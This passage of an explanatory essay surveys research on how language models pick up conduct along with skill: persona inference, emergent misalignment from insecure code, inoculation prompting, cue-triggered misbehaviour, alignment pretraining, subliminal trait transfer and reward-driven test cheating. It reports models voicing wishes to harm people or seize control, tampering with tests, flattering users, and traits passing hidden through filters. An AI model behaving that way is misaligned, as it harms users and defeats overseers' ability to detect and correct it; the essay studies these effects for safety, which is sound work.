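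The articles the network then generated were mostly as consistent as the originals. About 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could also identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. If each token is one claim and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, no method could do better than about 97.9%, because an author who believes everything will sometimes write five claims from the same set by chance. The network had apparently picked up nearly all the available evidence. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it wrote like that author 89% of the time.

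Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. The value of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and forcing that value up or down changed the tone of the reviews the network generated.

Andreas concludes from such cases that language models sometimes infer part of what a writer believes and wants, and that this inference shapes the text they produce. The inference can fail, as when a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then added that she always made it for them when they were a child.

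### From many writers to one assistant

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) compares the character a chatbot takes on in conversation to the object in a game of 20 questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot answering the questions never has to settle on an object. Each answer rules out some objects and leaves the rest possible. On this account, a conversation likewise narrows the set of roles the chatbot could be playing, and a second run from the same point could bring out a different one.

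Shanahan and colleagues don't mean that the model explicitly represents these roles. Andreas makes the stronger claim that models represent something about the writer. The classifier in the encyclopedia experiment supports this claim, at least for small networks.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply both ideas to commercial assistants such as Claude, made by their employer, Anthropic. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training, which is later training on conversations, then selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". The account therefore allows for a much more stable character than the game of 20 questions suggests. It also predicts that training on an example response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

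Some of the evidence comes from odd remarks by models. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and tie and would deliver goods in person. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model said its goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. It is hard to see how post-training would have rewarded these remarks, but they all resemble things people have written.

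Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in this activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The direction exists before post-training, when it corresponds to helpful, professional human characters. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant makes a model act as if it had forgotten that it is an AI.

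The account fits some behaviour badly. Models capable of advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, answered that it was incorrect and then retracted that answer. Certain strings of near-gibberish make models comply with harmful requests, though they would sway no human character. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the limits of the underlying network, which they liken to an author who can't write a character well enough. They may be right, but this explanation makes the account hard to refute, since almost any inhuman behaviour could be attributed to those limits. They also warn that current tools may detect what a model has kept from pretraining more easily than what it learned later, and they leave open whether a model could have aims separate from the character's.

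All three accounts imply that language models learn traits in groups. If a model infers from the words "my pupils" that the writer is a driving instructor, it will predict an instructor's vocabulary, knowledge of the law and respect for stop signs together, because these traits occurred together in its training text.

### Better than any of the players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a model trained to predict what its writers would do can sometimes do better than the best of them. They trained language models on the written moves of human chess games from the website Lichess, whose records for the first ten months of 2023 contain about a billion games. For each model, they left out all players above a certain rating. The models received only the moves and results, without ratings, a view of the board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the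 chess program Stockfish.

The models that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of roughly 1,500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass those players.

The improvement depended on a setting called the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest option. In its usual form, the temperature $\tau$ changes the predicted probabilities $p$ as follows:

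$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model draws each move with the probability it predicted. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every player is equally likely to have faced each position, the model's expected score at this temperature is the average of the players' scores, so it can't outperform the best player. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always plays its most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

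Suppose 60% of players find the right move in a position and the others are evenly divided among four blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies finds the right move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 90% of the time at 0.5, and practically always at 0.001. Lowering the temperature helps here because the players make different mistakes. If 60% had chosen the same blunder and 40% the right move, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the share of right moves to 31%, and 0.001 would reduce it to almost nothing.

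In the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked first from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions, and avoiding one blunder at a critical moment can decide a game.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its players' moves were less varied. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less as the rating limit rose. They argue that a player rated 1,000 resembles one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 differs from stronger players in more than random mistakes. This is plausible, though it rests on three sets of games. They also stress that the method only removes errors. The results give no evidence that a model found ideas its players couldn't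 have had.

A majority vote makes the taxi less likely to stop at the stop sign than the drivers it learned from. If 80% of drivers roll through, a clone with a temperature of 0.5 rolls through 94% of the time, and one with a temperature near zero practically always does. Lowering the temperature removes a novice's odd misjudgements, but it also makes a common violation more common. The chess experiments couldn't have shown this, because Lichess accepts only legal moves.

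### Shared falsehoods

Language models can learn popular misconceptions from the text they are trained on. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a myth or misunderstanding. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models that predict human text better also predict human errors better. Those were early models, and in 2022 OpenAI reported that versions of GPT-3 trained further with human feedback gave truthful and informative answers more often than the original.

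A model can give a false answer even when it is able to produce the right one. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as never having seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and then explained why this is wrong. The description of Pat determined which belief the model attributed to Pat.

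### Insecure code and the character behind it

The most striking evidence that models learn conduct along with skill is a result that Betley and colleagues published in 2025 and called "emergent misalignment". They took models that had already been through post-training and trained them further on answers to programming requests that contained code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available programming model.

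Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code didn't cause it either when the user had requested the code for educational purposes. The second control is more informative because those models were still learning to write flawed code, so the difference lay in what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

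Marks and colleagues explain the result as an inference about character. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. The figures are hypothetical, and training doesn't literally perform this calculation:

| Kind of writer | Probability at the start | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Probability after one unrequested flaw | After three | After three flaws that the user requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
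| Careful | 97% | 1% | 45% | Under 0.1% | 97% |
| Careless | 2% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 2% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 28% | 80% | 1% |

A single flaw could easily be an accident, but a writer who adds one every time is probably doing it on purpose. When the user asks for the flaw, all three kinds of writer supply it, so the flaw no longer helps tell them apart. The taxi that mistook itself for an ambulance made a similar inference from its own actions, but its mistake lasted only one drive. Here the training changes the model itself, so the new character appears in every later conversation.

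Later experiments fit this explanation. Models trained on wrong answers to medical questions also behaved harmfully on other subjects. A model trained to use outdated names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. Using old bird names isn't immoral, so the effect extends beyond bad behaviour. Models seem to pick up whatever else is typical of someone who would write the text they were trained on.

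Wang and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that separates a network's activity into features, and found one that became more active in the misaligned models. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The insecure code had apparently strengthened something the model had already learned from people's writing.

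*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of the models' earlier safety training. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since a model that loses its safety training may fall back on characters from pretraining. But erosion alone doesn't explain why training on the same kind of code did no damage when the user had asked for it.

The second control points to a problem with records of bystanders. Security teachers write vulnerable programs for their classes, and researchers publish them as warnings. The lesson around such a program, like the ambulance's siren, shows that the conduct was justified. If a data collection keeps the program but drops the lesson, the model loses the one piece of information that made the difference in the experiment.

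Models can also take over conduct from descriptions. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. In a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse. A self-driving taxi can learn only from drivers it sees, but a language model also learns from what people say about drivers, including complaints about those who don't stop.

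### Recordings of people at work

Written text mostly shows the finished product of people's work. To operate a computer, a model also needs to learn which menus people open and in what order, so companies have started to record this directly.

In April 2026 Meta told its employees in the United States that it would install software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional images of their screens. According to Fortune (2026), the software would run only on a list of designated apps and websites. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that Meta wanted the data because its models had trouble with simple operations such as choosing from a dropdown menu. An internal memo said that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". This closely matches learning from bystanders,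 except that these bystanders knew about the recording.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also wanted the company's agents to learn from the moments when employees "felt the need to intervene" in an agent's work. Unlike ordinary recordings, these corrections show that someone considered the agent's action wrong.

*Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that the resulting agents would replace them. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta paused the programme that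 month (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*), and it was still suspended in September. Meta has not said whether it used the data to train any model, so the programme provides no evidence about what an agent would take over from the people recorded.

A clerk who normally checks every invoice against an order might skip the check for one supplier because a manager approved it by phone. An administrator opens other people's files because the job requires it. A recording of their work contains the clicks but not the phone call or the job description, so an agent trained on it could learn to skip the check and open the files when neither reason applies. Access controls would stop some of this unless the agent runs under the administrator's account.

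Researchers could train one agent on data that includes violations and another on data without them, as suggested for driving models, and give both tasks in which a forbidden shortcut would save time. They could also give an agent trained on administrators' recordings the job of an ordinary clerk, leave the administrators' access available, and count how often the agent used it.

Letting people pause the recording protects their privacy but also changes what an agent can learn. Employees would pause mainly when handling sensitive material, so the recordings would contain few examples of people treating such material with care. Employees who fear being replaced also have some reason to mislead the software, though doing so would harm their own work.

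Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI sought a different kind of record. It asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs, together with the request that had led to it. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI wanted the files for training or only for testing its models. For training, the request would be valuable because, as in the insecure code experiment, it shows what the work was for. OpenAI also gave the contractors a tool for removing confidential details, but some of those details, such as who the client was or who had approved an exception, may be what made the work acceptable.

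## Can a language model be trained to keep the skill and leave the conduct?

A company that trains an office agent on recordings of its staff could mark or delete the recordings in which someone skipped a check. It could tell the model during training to expect skipped checks, or add examples of careful work. Or it could train the model on all the recordings and correct it afterwards. Researchers have tried all these methods on language models, mostly with written text.

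### Marking good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted to keep three things out of the models' output: offensive language, personal details such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks a common style guide. The method that did best overall, conditional training, works like this:

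1. An automatic scorer rates each sentence of text or line of code.
2. A program puts a control token in front of it, a special marker that means either "good" or "bad".
3. The model learns to predict the markers along with the text.
4. When someone uses the model, the software supplies the "good" marker and the model continues from there.

If $c_i$ is the marker for segment $x_i$, the model learns $P(c_1,x_1,c_2,x_2,\dots)$ and, when used, samples from $P(\,\cdot\mid c_1=\text{good})$. A model without markers has to infer what kind of writer it is continuing from the text alone, and the marker provides some of that information.

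On the scorer's scale from 0 to 1, text from an ordinary model had an average toxicity of 0.0141, and text from the conditional model had 0.0011. Filtering, which drops documents with poor average scores, was competitive and did best on code style. But for personal details and code style, it also reduced general ability the most, judged by how closely the model's predictions matched those of a much larger one. A filter can discard a rude post about engines even though a model could still learn about engines from it. The conditional models did about as well as ordinary ones on language tests but worse on programming problems.

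Using markers from the start of training helped. The score for personal details was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half. Korbak and colleagues mention later work that got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of the pretraining data.

A conditional model can still produce the bad text. When another model searched for prompts that would bring it out, the scores kept rising over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

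The method also depends on the scorer. Suppose 80 of 100 recordings at the stop sign show a rolling stop, and the scorer misses one in ten of the rolling stops. The recordings marked "good" then contain 20 full stops and 8 rolling ones, so a taxi asked for good driving rolls through about 29% of the time. Even a correct score can mislead the taxi when another driver has a different role. If the scorer marks the ambulance's driving as good because it is lawful, the taxi learns that good drivers sometimes pass the sign without stopping. To prevent this, the marker would have to mean "acceptable for a taxi".

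### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that calls for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) each published the idea in a paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

In their simplest example, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned (trained further) on these answers, picked up both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training example, the model almost never spoke Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals mainly reduced the use of capitals instead. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half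 included the Spanish instruction, the trained model answered in French.

The likely explanation is that training changes a model most when the model gives the training answer a low probability. With the cloning loss, the push towards an answer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is that probability. If a Spanish answer has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about Spanish, so its general habits stay as they were. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and found that "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation too.

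The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows training on insecure code, but the models still wrote insecure code without being asked. The instruction accounted for the malice but not the coding habit, so a company that wanted secure code would need a different instruction.

Wichers and colleagues measured what happens to the skill:

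| Skill in the data | Unwanted behaviour in the data | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Code that passes only the test shown | Less cheating and more correct solutions |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | Most of the lost accuracy came back, with the best instruction |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Praising users and telling them they are right, as they always were in the data | Less agreement with users who were wrong, usually with a small loss of skill |
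| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Insults | Fewer insults and slightly more persuasive replies |

The first row is the most encouraging for learning from bad examples. Every solution in the training data cheated, yet with two of the four instructions the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned code syntax and how to follow a request.

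The wording of the instruction matters a good deal. Instructions that brought out more of the behaviour before training usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against agreeing with users who are wrong, while the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" worked much worse. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when asked to.

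Inoculation protects habits that a model already has. GPT-4.1 answered in English before the experiment and continued to do so. A self-driving taxi that has learned only from people who roll through stop signs has no earlier habit of stopping for inoculation to protect.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that several of these remedies hide bad conduct without removing it. They asked models open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and then repeated the questions with some detail that recalled the training data:

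| Training | Misaligned answers, no cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary assistant answers | Under 0.4% | 22.3%, when asked to format the answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish | 0%, to a user bored on a road trip | 8.7%, to a user bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1%, when the question mentioned preparing a class |

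The result in the last row revises the earlier finding by Betley and colleagues that training on insecure code caused no wider harm if the user had asked for the code. GPT-4.1 did show wider harm when the question resembled the training requests, though GPT-4o showed little (0.3%).

An inoculation prompt can become a cue for the conduct it was meant to suppress. The team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. When the instruction was given again after training, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the Hitler answer, so the models were responding to the wording more than to its meaning.

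Cues had less effect when a model was trained on its own answers. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the exact inoculation prompt brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time in a GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, and 21.6% in one trained on another model's. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. This method is also hard to apply to learning from bystanders, because their behaviour is by definition someone else's.

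For the taxi, this would mean stopping correctly on every test route and then rolling through a junction like those where its demonstrators failed to stop. Testers would have to include such junctions to detect the problem.

### Adding examples of the right conduct

Trainers can also leave the bad records in and add good ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using descriptions of how AI systems behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most mentions of AI removed. Two more received extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's.

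The researchers then posed 4,174 situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant and offered it a good and a bad action. The added documents dealt with some of these situations but not others:

| Pretraining text | Bad action chosen, situations like those in the added documents | Bad action chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
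| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. A model trained on almost no text about AI in difficult situations has to guess what an assistant would do there, and the added documents supplied that information. The low rate in the last column suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions.

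All four models then went through the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

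Trainers can add the documents late in pretraining. After assistant training, a model that had received them only in the last 1% of pretraining chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had received them throughout. Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. However, the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. The models also only had to pick one of two written options, which is easier than acting well over a long task, and each condition had only one training run.

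This approach suits the problem of roles because it doesn't try to work out what the demonstrators were allowed to do. Hardly anyone on the web writes in the role of an AI assistant, and no human driver has the role of a driverless taxi. A taxi company could likewise add simulated journeys in which a driverless taxi keeps to its licence conditions, without changing its recordings of human drivers.

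### Traits that pass through a filter

Filtering removes useful skill, and it can also fail to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits. Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through data that don't mention it. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that they told a model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed any references to owls. A second model trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% after training on numbers from a neutral model. Violent attitudes passed between models in a similar way.

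The effect mostly requires teacher and student to start from the same model, and a theorem by Cloud and colleagues indicates why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and training moves the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input, let $J$ describe how the outputs change as the parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

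$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any input, including strings of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. If $\Delta$ moved the teacher towards a preference for owls, the student moves slightly towards it too. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, so the expression is no longer a square and the overlap can have either sign.

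The proof covers one step near the shared start, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that this guarantees nothing about a whole training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a longer run with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match three of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits, yet it recognised 55% of digits correctly. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to the 10% expected by chance, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

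The effect is less dependable in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to the network, and not when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, saw the effect mainly when something limited how far the student could change, and found that more data made the effect stronger.

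Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift because it helps predict the numbers. Another model represents owls by a different direction, so training on the numbers doesn't shift it toward owls in the same way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) produced the shift directly, without an instruction, and traits then passed to the student even without low-rank adaptation, so avoiding low-rank adaptation isn't a reliable safeguard.

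Traits can also last through several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations of a model, each on numbers generated by the one before. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers about animals, and the tenth in 21.1%. The tenth mentioned no owls when the usual system prompt was removed, but its internal activity still showed a preference for them.

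Readable text can carry a trait as well. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training student models on faithful paraphrases by a model that preferred dolphins made them choose dolphins more often, by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) covers a version in which a model with a trait selects which pairs of better and worse answers to keep. That version does work between different models, so a model used to filter records might pass on its own leanings through the records it keeps. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that detected and blocked such traits in tests without harming performance on the task.

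People don't start from the same parameters as a language model, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to pick up human bystanders' conduct from records that don't show it. The theorem matters when models learn from other models. Suppose a taxi company's driving system rolls through stop signs. The company trains its next system, starting from the same network, on the current one's journeys and deletes every scene with a stop sign. The new system could in principle still learn the habit from the way the old one parks.

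### What later training removes

Assistant training, the post-training that gives a chatbot its character, uses examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. This corrects for imitation by directly making answers that suit the assistant's own position more likely.

Assistant training works best on the behavior its examples cover. Tice and colleagues used safety examples that dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxic language, and their ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time in situations involving deception or power. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code and trained it on up to 10,000 good assistant answers. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared in the standard test. When the prompt asked for Python formatting, the rate was still 0.41%, which is low but about ten times the rate in the standard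 test. Companies use far more assistant training, so their models may retain less of the misaligned behavior.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards a model for results, such as code that passes its tests. A common version also penalises the model for moving far from its earlier probabilities $\pi_0$. With full optimisation, the probability of a course of action $y$ with reward $r(y)$ becomes

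$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two ways of earning the same reward keep the same odds as before. Take an office agent that learned from staff who skip a check on 80% of invoices. If the reward depends only on whether the invoice goes out, the agent still skips 80% of checks after training. If skipping also saves time worth 0.1 points, and $\beta$ is 0.1, it skips 92%. If an audit takes off a full point for every missing check, it skips well under 0.1%.

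Outcome training can remove incompetence, because mistakes lower the reward, and it can also remove misconduct that the reward penalizes. But it strengthens misconduct that raises the reward, and it can add misconduct that no demonstrator showed, such as tampering with tests. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompting in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, which substantially reduced the emergent misalignment that followed from cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a model remained misaligned in some contexts after training on human feedback.

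### What the trainer has to know

| Method | What the trainer must know about the demonstrators | What the trainer must know besides |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Which of their actions were bad | Whether each action would be acceptable in the learner's role |
| Filtering | Which of their actions were bad and, if they are models, what they started from | How much skill the deleted records contain |
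| Inoculation | What kind of misconduct the records contain | Which wording brings it out |
| Adding examples | Nothing | How the learner should act in its own role |
| Assistant training | Nothing, though it helps to know which habits need correcting | What a good answer looks like |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Nothing | How to measure every result that matters |

Marking and filtering take the most work because a person or an automated system has to judge each record, whereas inoculation needs only a description. Tan and colleagues showed this with a data set in which half the programs were insecure and a secret phrase in the request indicated which ones. Adding one general instruction about unusual phrases to every example largely stopped the phrase from causing misbehaviour, even though the instruction didn't identify the phrase or the insecure programs. Wichers and colleagues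 found that such instructions did little harm when the data contained no misconduct, except in one case where the model became worse at following instructions.

When a person's role permitted their conduct, the most accurate explanation for it is the role. A company could label an administrator's recordings "you are an administrator" in training and then tell the finished agent that it is a clerk. The experiment with Bob suggests that a model can attach behaviour to an identity like this, but the experiments with cues suggest that some of the administrator's habits would return whenever the clerk's work looked like the administrator's. The company would also still need to know who made each recording.
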